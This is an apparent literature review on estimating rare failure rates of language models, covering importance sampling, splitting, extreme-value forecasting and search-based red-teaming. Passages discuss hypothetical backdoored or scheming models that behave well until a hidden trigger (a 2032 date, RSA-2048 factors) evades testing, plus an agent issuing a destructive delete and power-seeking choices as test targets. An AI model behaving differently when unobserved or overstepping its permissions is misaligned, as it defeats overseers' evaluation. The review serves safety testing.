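A model can occasionally give a bad answer to a question it usually answers well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful.

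To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used an unsafe version of the model as the proposal. They recorded the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. To avoid extreme weights, they could blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or steer only the first few tokens. They chose the settings with the cross-entropy objective, using a tenth of the requests.

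The method matched the results of random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and some rewordings changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too low for 10,000 random samples to confirm. It may be correct, or it may be too low because the steered model seldom gives the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 itself would give.

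Yang and colleagues train the proposal instead. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the model's weights to make the rare event common. The event almost never appears at first, so each training step raises a substitute score that has a usable gradient. A penalty keeps the new model close to the original, and the method strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too unequal.

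The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and the substitute score was that token's average log-probability. These events are trivial, but they have reliable reference rates. The model gives every token a probability at every step, so a researcher can estimate the rate by adding up those probabilities along ordinary runs, without waiting for the token to appear. This works for rates as low as one in a billion, where counting occurrences would take about 100 billion runs for a 10% standard error.

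For 50-token texts and events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of attempts, while random sampling needed about 92 million. Training took another 38,400 runs per event, but even including those runs, the trained proposal reduced computing by an average factor of more than 800 at all three text lengths. A factor of ten is a loose standard, though, since an event with a true rate of one in 50 million could be estimated at one in 5 million or one in 500 million and still count as a success.

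The savings were much smaller when the event required several words. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small when three words had to appear in a set order within ten tokens, again to within a factor of ten.

| Words, in order | True rate | Random samples | Samples after training | Saving in computing, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42-fold |
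| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

Training a proposal wastes computing on the two most common events and begins to save it when events are as rare as about one in 30,000. When the words could appear in any order, the best saving was 11-fold. The proposal then had to cover every order, and covering many routes to the same event makes these estimates difficult.

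The substitute score can itself make the search miss a region of failures. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A score that rewards the delete command alone is safe to use, because every failure includes one. The search will waste draws on agents that lacked permission, but it won't miss a type of failure. A score that rewards only some of the failures is worse, because the penalty can't recover the unrewarded ones.

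A tester can also avoid a learned proposal altogether, as Liu, Didier and colleagues do in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They pause the model at several points while it writes and group the unfinished answers by how likely they look to end in the rare failure. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and four look likely to fail. The method continues 50 copies from that group, which share its total weight of 0.04, and 50 from the rest, which share 0.96. At the end, the tester adds up the weights of the answers that failed to estimate the probability of failure. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups. Poor grouping only makes it less precise, but if the failure is rare enough, the tester may again see no failures.

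### Putting a violation score into an estimator

These studies measured wrong majority answers, harmful or misaligned replies, particular words, profanity, and overly long or repetitive answers, but not contradictions. Splitting can still be used for contradictions because it requires only a score that rises as the model gets closer to failure, and the signed violation score does this.

For example, in a negation check with a tolerance of 0.2, the signed violation score v is above zero when the probabilities given to a question and its negation add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. The tester defines the input distribution by writing a template such as "Will inflation in [country] exceed [threshold] in [year]?", which also generates the negated question, and setting separate probabilities for each slot. The tester draws 1,000 pairs and keeps the 100 with the highest v. To make new pairs,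 the tester picks one slot of a surviving pair, redraws it from its original probabilities, and accepts the change if v stays at or above the current level. Because the slots are independent and the redraw uses their original probabilities, the pairs still follow the input distribution, restricted to those at or above that level. The levels might rise from −0.15 to −0.08 to −0.03 and eventually to the violation threshold of zero. At a failure rate of one in a million, this would take about 5,500 pairs, or 11,000 calls. Random sampling would take about six million calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

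Rounded answers would leave many pairs tied on the same v. A cut meant to keep the top 10% might then keep 37%, and the tester has to multiply by the true share. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and that they don't yet correct for them. If the tester averages several answers to reduce random variation, much as Kim and colleagues do with the majority vote, the rate will include lasting contradictions but leave out most accidental ones.

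Gradient methods need more care with the substitute score, because the forecasts in a negation pair can add up to more or less than 1. A proposal trained to raise both probabilities would find only the contradictions where the sum is too high, and its estimate would leave out those where the sum is too low.

Steering the outputs looks less promising for contradictions. The tester would have to steer the answers to at least two questions and multiply their weights to get the weight of the set. Each answer's weight is already a product over every token, so small differences accumulate. The longest texts in Yang and colleagues' tests had 50 tokens, while a current model may reason for thousands of tokens before it gives a probability.

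Templates make p(x) easy to calculate, but real users' questions don't come from templates. A tester with a log of real questions can't say how probable a newly written question is, so the new question's weight is undefined. One solution is to test only questions from the log and to sample some more often than others. Suppose a tester makes negation pairs from a million logged questions and runs them all through a cheap open model. Half the draws then come from the 1% of pairs with the highest violation scores on that model, and each of these draws gets a weight of 0.02. The other half come from the remaining pairs, and each gets a weight of 1.98.

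This limits the damage when the proxy model has different faults from the target. Contradictions outside the top 1% turn up about half as often as in random sampling and count about double, so the estimate doesn't depend on the proxy being right, though the number of draws saved does. If the top 1% of pairs contains 99% of the target's contradictions, random sampling needs about 25 times as many draws for the same precision. If it contains 80%, random sampling needs only about 2.4 times as many, because the few contradictions outside the top 1% account for most of the uncertainty.

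## The case for extrapolating to failures never observed

Importance sampling and splitting both return an estimate of zero if they draw no failures. This is most likely with the failures that are hardest to find, so some researchers argue that a usable estimate must not depend on finding one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out this view most fully. It treats a team of testers as a random process that produces inputs. Even if the team never finds a failure, its process has some probability of producing one, and a developer needs to know that probability.

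The structure of a model may reveal the rate of a failure that nobody has observed. Suppose a failure requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is strongly active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the failure rate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could confirm that figure by sampling, but it is easy to measure how often each feature is strongly active.

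Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy. The hashes behave like random numbers, so each one should come up about once in 2²⁵⁶ inputs.

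### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton also set up a task to measure how well such estimates work. A small language model reads a random string of tokens, and the tester estimates how often it ranks a particular rare token as the most likely to come next. The researchers used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, including English words, Python code and hexadecimal digits. To get reference rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. For each model and kind of input, they picked up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimate was limited to roughly 65,000 model calls, so random sampling would usually have found no input that produced the target token.

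Two of their methods use importance sampling guided by gradients. The first raises the probability of each token in each position separately, according to its average estimated effect on the target's score. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both methods still have to find inputs that produce the target.

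### Recombining activations

Their third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find such an input. It works on the activations that the model's last step converts into a score for every token.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Rescale them so that all directions vary equally and are uncorrelated.
3. Find the direction in which the smallest departure from the average would make the target token the top choice.
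4. Split each activation into a, the part along that direction, and b, everything else.
5. Add every a to every b, which gives n² synthetic activations, and calculate the share that would produce the target.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The computer can count them quickly by sorting the a parts, without listing every pair.

As a simplified example, suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is large on one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs contains about ten large a's and ten large b's, but probably none on the same input. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives about 10 × 10 = 100 hits among 100 million pairs, or one in a million. This estimate is correct if a and b are independent.

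If b is large on one in 100 of the inputs where a is large, the true rate is one in 100,000, ten times the estimate. If the two are never large together, the true rate is zero and the estimate is too high. Rescaling doesn't prevent either error, because it removes only correlation, which is an average over mostly ordinary inputs. In the first case, the correlation between "a is large" and "b is large" is 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 10,000.

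Wu and Hilton also show that the gain depends on how evenly the two parts, a and b, contribute. If only a matters, recombining doesn't help, and estimating a rate of one in 100 million takes about 100 million samples. If a and b follow bell curves, about 10,000 samples are enough when they contribute equally, and about 28,000 when b counts twice as much as a.

They scored each estimate by R − ln R − 1, where R is the true rate divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average scores, where lower is better. The constant is the best single guess for all the tokens.

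| Model | Constant | QLD | Importance sampling, separate tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

QLD beat the constant but lost to both kinds of importance sampling at every model size, and its advantage over the constant shrank from 0.80 to 0.46 as the models grew. With many more samples, it improved but levelled off before matching importance sampling. Wu and Hilton take this as a sign that the independence assumption is what limits QLD. The scores overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known rates, which a tester who doesn't know the rates can't do.

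A simpler method fits a bell curve to the margin between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the target would have the highest score. It did only slightly better than the constant estimate, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating from near misses by fitting the most familiar curve.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the recombination step with multilevel splitting. The method moves activations instead of text, so it never has to find an input. It first fits a distribution, called the prior, to about 65,000 activations from ordinary inputs. The prior models each rescaled coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more common.

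The method starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how far the target token is from being the top choice. At each level, it keeps the best 40%, copies them, and moves each copy in 900 small random steps. The slope of the prior steers these steps toward plausible activations. Estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

Parulekar and Liu tested it on Wu and Hilton's task without adjusting the estimates, and scored them with two losses. The first penalizes an estimate equally for being ten times too high or ten times too low. The second is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's, so it penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates. Both stay finite when an estimate is zero.

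| Model | Equal penalties: QLD | Equal penalties: splitting | Underestimates cost more: QLD | Underestimates cost more: splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Under equal penalties, splitting was clearly better on the one-layer and four-layer models. The two methods did about equally well on the two-layer model, mainly because splitting did very badly on hexadecimal strings. Both importance-sampling methods did much worse because they often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

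QLD performed best under the second loss, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, because it usually overestimates. An estimate 1,000 times too high has a loss of about 6, while one 1,000 times too low has a loss of about 990, so a few severe underestimates can greatly increase a method's average loss. On seven of the eight kinds of input to the one-layer model, QLD's average loss was between 3.8 and 6.2. A method whose estimates were always 400 times too high would have an average loss of about 5.

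A safety tester may prefer overestimates to underestimates, but an estimate 400 times too high could make a safe model look dangerous. QLD also doesn't reliably overestimate. Its average loss on hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model was about 14,600, which only severe underestimates can produce.

Splitting depends heavily on the prior. Parulekar and Liu tried different priors for 12 target tokens on hexadecimal strings. With a bell curve, the estimates for 11 of the 12 tokens were at least 1,000 times too low. With their usual Student-t distribution, only one estimate was that far off, and with a more extreme version of it, none were. The choice made little difference on two other kinds of input. A tester can't tell from ordinary activations alone which prior is right, because the priors differ most where there are hardly any data. Parulekar and Liu chose theirs by testing on tokens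 common enough to count, with rates between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. This is sensible, but it assumes that rarer tokens behave similarly.

Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal the problem. Five runs for the same token gave nearly the same answer, and differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. The method can also reach activations that no text would produce, and it takes about seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with just over a second for QLD.

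*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to the activations of a safety model that screens messages. Its estimates of how often users get past a model's safeguards were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average. But the method needs labelled examples of failures to set up the score, so it can't be used when nobody has found a failure.

### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

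Extreme-value forecasting requires much less access to the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad answer on any one run. Testers can estimate this probability by asking the question many times or, for a fixed answer, calculate it from the model's token probabilities.

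The forecast uses only the ten questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to ln S(ψ), where S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. Extending the line shows how high the scores should go in a larger set. The basis for this is extreme-value theory, which says that the maximum of a large sample tends toward one of three standard forms under fairly general conditions. A straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive argument for expecting that form here, but no proof.

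Two points are enough to show how the extrapolation works. Suppose that, among 1,000 questions, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. These mark the top 1% and the top 0.1% of questions. As the questions became ten times rarer, the magnitude of the exponent fell by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the highest probability should be about 10^−2.67 (0.2%) among 10,000 questions and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) among 100,000. Small errors grow as the forecast extends further. If the highest observed probability had been half as large, the forecast for 100,000 questions would have been 0.6%.

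Jones and colleagues tested this on questions designed to obtain instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 questions per substance and forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary questions determined the shape of the tail. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

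| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability in a larger set of questions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row is the closest to a failure rate. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when the share was too small for the sample to measure. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of several thousand.

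Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The extreme-value fit underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per question and looked for key information anywhere in the answer. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability was below 0.5 in the smaller set but above 0.5 in the larger one.

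They also applied the method to system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model. They forecast how often such a prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11.

These results support extrapolating by a factor of up to about 1,000, to questions of the same kind. That could extend deployment simulation to behaviours too rare for it to measure directly. Jones and colleagues believe their forecasts could extend much further, but checking this would take millions or billions of questions.

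Jones and colleagues also argue that optimizers can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate risk. An optimizer may find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it. It may also miss real failures because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst one. The first criticism is convincing when an optimizer ignores the input distribution, though adaptive stress testing was designed to address it. The second applies to forecasting too, since a sample can miss the inputs that matter. Jones and colleagues accept that their method depends on assumptions, and suggest weighing forecasts and optimizer results together.

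### Hidden triggers

Extrapolation works only if the unseen failures have the same causes as the near misses in the sample. Hilton (2025), in a talk called *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on other dates might produce no near misses.

A model can have a sharp fault of this kind without scheming. Suppose a model always contradicts itself on questions that mention one particular date, and one question set in 50,000 mentions it. A sample of 1,000 sets has a 98% chance of including no set that does. In that case, the ten highest probabilities come from ordinary difficult questions, and the forecast is the same as it would be without the fault. But the fault would cause about 20 contradictions in a million uses.

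Access to activations doesn't solve this by itself. QLD and the fitted prior both use activations from ordinary inputs, which may show no sign of what happens when the trigger appears. Even the hash example has this weakness, because treating the hashes as random would still give the old estimate if someone altered the model to give a chosen output for one secret input.

One reply is that the trigger has to be somewhere in the model's weights, even if no test has activated it. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes to start from a description of the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it, without sampling inputs. In principle, this calculation could detect a mechanism that has never been active.

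The center also argues that the estimate needn't be accurate, because it only has to distinguish an honest model from one that misbehaves only when it believes it is safe. The dishonest model will occasionally misjudge the situation, so its failure rate should be well above the honest model's. This is plausible for the 2032 example, since the model might read a story set in 2032 and conclude that this is the real date.

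It is much less plausible when the trigger is hard to mistake. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi recounts an example from Paul Christiano, the center's founder, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, so it will hardly ever be fooled. Testers who don't know the factors can't write the trigger, and any input distribution they construct gives it an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate on that distribution would therefore look reassuring. The center acknowledges the problem and hopes to build the model's expectations about future inputs into the estimate. Matolcsi, who used to work there, knows of no proposed way to do this.

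Matolcsi raises another problem that doesn't involve triggers. Suppose a failure requires a prompt to be extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure rate is eight in a trillion. But unkind prompts may often also be untrue, and how often depends on the people who write them, so studying the model may not reveal it. According to Matolcsi, the center replies that an estimate needs to reflect only what the model "knows" about such links. After a year at the center, Matolcsi still can't explain what that standard means.

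*ARC progress update* (2025) describes the center's new, narrower goal of outperforming random sampling at predicting a network's outputs. Parulekar and Liu report that Wilson Wu and colleagues achieved this in 2026 for some wide networks with random weights, including on rare events. This is progress, but those networks were untrained, so the result doesn't yet show that the approach could detect a trigger learned in training.

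### What forecasting contradictions would take

All these tests measured single outputs. A contradiction involves at least two answers from separate calls, which makes extreme-value forecasting easier in one respect, because the tester can combine answers across calls. The elicitation probability of a set of questions is the chance that the model's answers break the check. For a negation pair, the tester can ask each question 1,000 times and compare every answer to the first with every answer to the second, which gives a million combinations from 2,000 calls. QLD also combines samples this way, but here the answers really are independent as long as the calls share no memory or search results.

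Suppose a contradiction occurs only when both probabilities are unusually high, and each is unusually high in 1% of answers. With 1,000 answers to each question, comparing them one to one would reveal a contradiction in only about a tenth of such tests. Comparing every answer to one question with every answer to the other gives about 10 × 10 = 100 contradictions in a million combinations, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. A smaller version, with 1,000 pairs of questions and 100 answers per question, takes 200,000 calls, which would cost about $500 at the prices Potash paid for GPT-6.1 Sol.

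This mostly forecasts accidental contradictions. To forecast lasting ones, the tester would average repeated answers and extrapolate how often the signed violation score exceeds zero, the point where violations begin. Suppose the score exceeds −0.15 for one set in 100 and −0.10 for one in 1,000. If the rate keeps falling tenfold for every 0.05, the score will exceed zero for one set in 100,000. A bell curve through the same two points gives about one in 500,000, and the sample can't show which estimate is right.

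The tester can at least check the method at a looser threshold, by forecasting how often the score exceeds −0.05 and then counting how often it does in a larger sample. Rounded answers would make this harder, since the ten highest scores might take only one or two different values.

The activation methods need more changes. They predict one token from one run of a model, while a contradiction depends on two runs whose answers should be closely linked. Recombining activations from different questions would destroy that link. Suppose a model never contradicts itself and its forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the tester pairs the model's answer to one question with its answer to the negation of a different question, their sum will differ from 1 by more than 0.2 in 64% of cases, and all of these apparent contradictions will be false.

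The Alignment Research Center describes the same problem inside a single network. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the results agree, which they always do. But a method that models each layer separately, and can't follow the function, treats the results as two independent coin flips and predicts disagreement half the time.

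An activation method for forecasting contradictions would have to keep the two runs of each pair together and recombine only the parts that are independent once the question is fixed. It would also need the model to answer in a single token, so a model that reasons at length first would pose the same difficulty for this method as for gradient searches.

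## Does optimization find more violations than random sampling for the same effort?

Optimization usually finds more of the large, rare violations, while random sampling often does as well or better on common ones. This pattern appears in a chess experiment, a yearly competition for falsification tools and recent tests of language-model applications. The size of optimization's advantage is much less certain, because few comparisons give both methods the same resources and count their results the same way.

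### What a fair comparison needs

Optimization and random sampling should get the same number of model calls, including every call the search makes. Suppose a search for contradictory negation pairs averages five answers to each question to reduce noise in its score. It uses ten calls per pair, so 1,000 of its trials use as many calls as 5,000 random pairs with one answer to each question. A search may also need a surrogate model, a language model to write each question, or several practice runs to choose its settings, and a count of trials leaves these out.

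The two methods should also search the same inputs. In ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that look for failures in simulated machines, one rule requires a car that shifts into first gear to stay there for 2.5 seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for random sampling with two input formats. When the throttle and brake could jump only every five seconds, random sampling found a violation after about 21 simulations on average. With a freer format, it found one violation in about 14,400 simulations. A tester who gave an optimizer the first format and random sampling the second could credit the optimizer with a 700-fold improvement that came entirely from the format.

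Searches need repeated runs because their results depend on where they start. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compares three strategies for evolving algorithms with language models. On one task, the strategy that did worst with one run did best with forty, and the ranking also changed with the budget. A comparison at a single budget can therefore favour a method that would rank lower at a larger one.

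Finally, the tester should count distinct failures. A genetic algorithm that finds one contradiction will produce many slight variations on it, and 300 of those may reveal no more than the first. The tester should choose a rule for grouping them, apply the same rule to both methods, and rerun each violation before counting it.

### Rotated chess boards

Fluri and colleagues directly compared optimization with random sampling for finding contradictions. They set Leela to search 1,600 nodes per rating and looked for pawnless boards whose rating changed when they rotated the board. Both sides had the same four pieces.

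Their genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when the board was turned by 180 degrees. In every generation, it selected high-scoring boards, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and changed each board at random, for example by moving one piece or replacing a knight with a bishop on both sides. After at most 20 generations it began again with 1,000 new boards, and it stopped after analysing 50,000 in total. Random sampling also used 50,000 boards. The researchers reran the genetic algorithm to see how stable its results were.

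The genetic algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling but several times as many large ones. Gaps above 0.75 appeared on about 0.01% of the random boards, 0.09% of the boards in the algorithm's first run and 0.2% in its second, or roughly 5, 45 and 100 boards out of 50,000. The second run also found a gap above 1.0, larger than any that random sampling found.

The paper reports "up to 9×" more failures, which is the first run's ratio at the 0.75 threshold. The second run's ratio would be 20. The researchers had earlier announced a ratio of up to 40, based on 0.4% against 0.01%. They revised their chess results between versions of the paper. In a different check, for example, the share of gaps above 0.05 with a one-node search rose from 46.3% to 53.9%. The ratio of 40 therefore probably comes from an earlier round of the experiment.

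All three ratios also divide by a very small number. A random sample with five failures could easily have had two or eleven. The ratio of 9 could therefore reflect a true advantage of anywhere from about 4 to 28, so the data support little more precision than "several times as many."

The scoring may have understated the optimizer's advantage. In the main experiment on random boards, Fluri and colleagues compared each board with seven rotated or reflected copies and kept the largest gap. If they did the same here, each random board had more chances to fail and needed eight ratings from Leela, while each of the optimizer's boards needed two. That would help explain why random sampling found more small gaps, and would mean the optimizer used only a quarter as many ratings.

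This count may overstate optimization's advantage. The search could rotate a board by 180 degrees, which gives the same pair of boards in the opposite order and so the same contradiction. If every search ran for its full 20 generations, 50,000 boards were enough for only two and a half searches. Many of the 45 large gaps could therefore be variations on a few positions. Grouping boards that share most of their pieces would show how many separate weaknesses each method found.

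### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP offers a broader comparison, although it tests machines and not AI models' answers. Its benchmarks include an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a line of five cars, a pacemaker, a steam condenser and the system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. The organizers added five synthetic models in 2025 to address a shortage of benchmarks (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, 2025). Eight tools took part in 2026, with ten runs per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per run. The organizers also included uniform random sampling for comparison.

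With the fixed input format, random sampling found a failure in all ten runs on 15 of the 29 requirements. ATheNA, a tool based on simulated annealing, needed more simulations than random sampling on nine of those 15, even though its team had studied each model and written extra scoring rules to guide the search.

The table shows five requirements that range from easy to hard for random sampling. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs. ForeSee uses tree search to choose which part of a requirement to try to violate, then optimizes the score for that part. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for each step that contributes to a violation.

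| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | ForeSee | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car that shifts into first gear stays there for 2.5 seconds | 10 (21) | 10 (86) | 10 (34) | 10 (41) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) |
| Neighbouring cars in a line stay more than 7.5 apart | 6 (397) | 3 (47) | 10 (102) | 10 (40) |
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) |
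| The last two cars keep returning to a gap of at least 8 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (523) | 8 (44) |

About one random input in 20 breaks the first-gear rule, and none of the three optimizers did better than random sampling there. About one in 500 breaks the rule in the second row, where CRLFal needed a ninth as many simulations as random sampling. On the 120 speed limit, random sampling found no violations in 15,000 simulations. By the rule of three, fewer than one input in 5,000 breaks that limit, so random sampling would need more than 5,000 simulations on average, over 160 times the 31 that CRLFal needed.

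But ATheNA found no violation of that speed limit in any of its ten runs. Simulated annealing also never found a speed-limit violation in the tests by Akazaki and colleagues. When failures are rare, optimization can take far less work than random sampling, but it may find no more violations if the optimizer doesn't suit the problem.

The averages leave out failed runs, so they can make a tool look more efficient than it is. On the third requirement, ATheNA appears to be eight times faster than random sampling, but it failed in seven of its ten runs. If every failed run used all 1,500 simulations, ATheNA used about 3,500 simulations per success and random sampling about 1,400.

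A new entrant, GLLMPro, uses GPT-5 to propose inputs, given the requirement, the signal names and the scores so far. It broke the 120 speed limit on the first simulation in all ten runs. This makes sense, because anyone who knows what a throttle does would try holding it open without braking, while random settings rarely do that for 20 seconds. On the pacemaker, GLLMPro succeeded in every run and needed about five simulations on average, whereas random sampling succeeded in six runs and needed 576. On a rule about fourth gear, however, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations and random sampling needed 48.

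That approach should suit contradictions well, since a language model can predict which kinds of question are likely to produce them in another model. However, the competition counts simulations but not calls to GPT-5. That omission would matter more when the system under test is a language model, because proposing a test could take as much compute as running it.

The tools found no violation of the steam condenser's requirement, which is to keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds. With the fixed format, they also found no violation of one of the synthetic requirements. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner, partly because some teams tuned their tools for each experiment and some skipped requirements.

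### Language-model applications

Researchers have now run similar comparisons on language models. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots for unsafe answers and car assistants for mistakes in navigation and in controlling functions such as the windows. Each test started as a list of features, such as a topic, a level of politeness and a type of misspelling. A language model turned the list into a request, and the system's answer received a score. A genetic algorithm called STELLAR then combined and changed the feature lists that had produced the worst answers.

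Every method had two hours per run, enough for roughly 900 tests, and the results are averages over six runs. Random sampling drew from the same features as the search. The search's advantage varied with how many failures random sampling found. The table groups 15 of the 18 combinations of system and model, leaving out an industrial car-control assistant.

| Failures found by random sampling per run | Combinations | STELLAR's failures divided by random sampling's, on average |
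|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 40 to 100 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Over 100 | 4 | 1.7 |

As in the competition, optimization gains more over random sampling where failures are rarer. This is partly because the number of tests limits the possible gain when failures are common. In one case, random sampling found 198 failures in a run of 900 tests, so no method could find more than about 4.5 times as many in the same number of tests. On the industrial car-control assistant, guided search did significantly better than the unguided methods with only one of three models.

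An earlier study, *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. Its search exposed an average of 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, and up to 4.3 times as many.

Random sampling found a wider variety of unsafe answers. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and took equally large samples from each method. On the chatbots, STELLAR's samples covered 50% of the clusters, compared with 65% for random sampling. The difference was greatest for gpt-oss-120b, at 25% compared with 54%, even though STELLAR found 155 failures there and random sampling found 21. This test is somewhat unfair to STELLAR because it discards most of the failures STELLAR found. A tester who runs the search for two hours gets all 155, which may cover more clusters than random sampling's 21.

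A modified search largely solved the problem by rewarding tests that differ from earlier failures and regularly replacing unsuccessful tests with new ones. The best version covered 78% of the clusters overall, the same as random sampling, and found more failures than random sampling in 16 of the 18 combinations. The added variety meant that it found fewer failures than plain STELLAR. On the open-source navigation assistant with GPT-5, it found 116 failures, compared with 209 for plain STELLAR and 56 for random sampling.

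An equal time limit is a reasonable substitute for an equal number of calls because it counts the search's own computing time. It also makes the results depend on how quickly the models reply, so a tester with a fixed number of calls might see a different ratio. The judge's errors are a more serious concern. GPT-4o-mini decided which answers were unsafe, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.79 out of 1. STELLAR used scores from the same model to guide its search, which would also have steered it toward safe answers that the judge wrongly marked as unsafe. Some of its extra failures may therefore be false alarms.

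None of these failures were contradictions, and none were very rare. Even in the hardest case, random sampling found about 16 failures in a two-hour run, or about one in every 60 tests. STELLAR's first 20 tests are random anyway. At rates like these, optimization gives developers more examples to study, but they don't need it to discover that a problem exists. The same is true of the forecasters that Potash tested.

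### Superhuman Go programs

The most striking success for optimization comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes how researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. The amateur player Kellin Pelrine also defeated KataGo in 2022.

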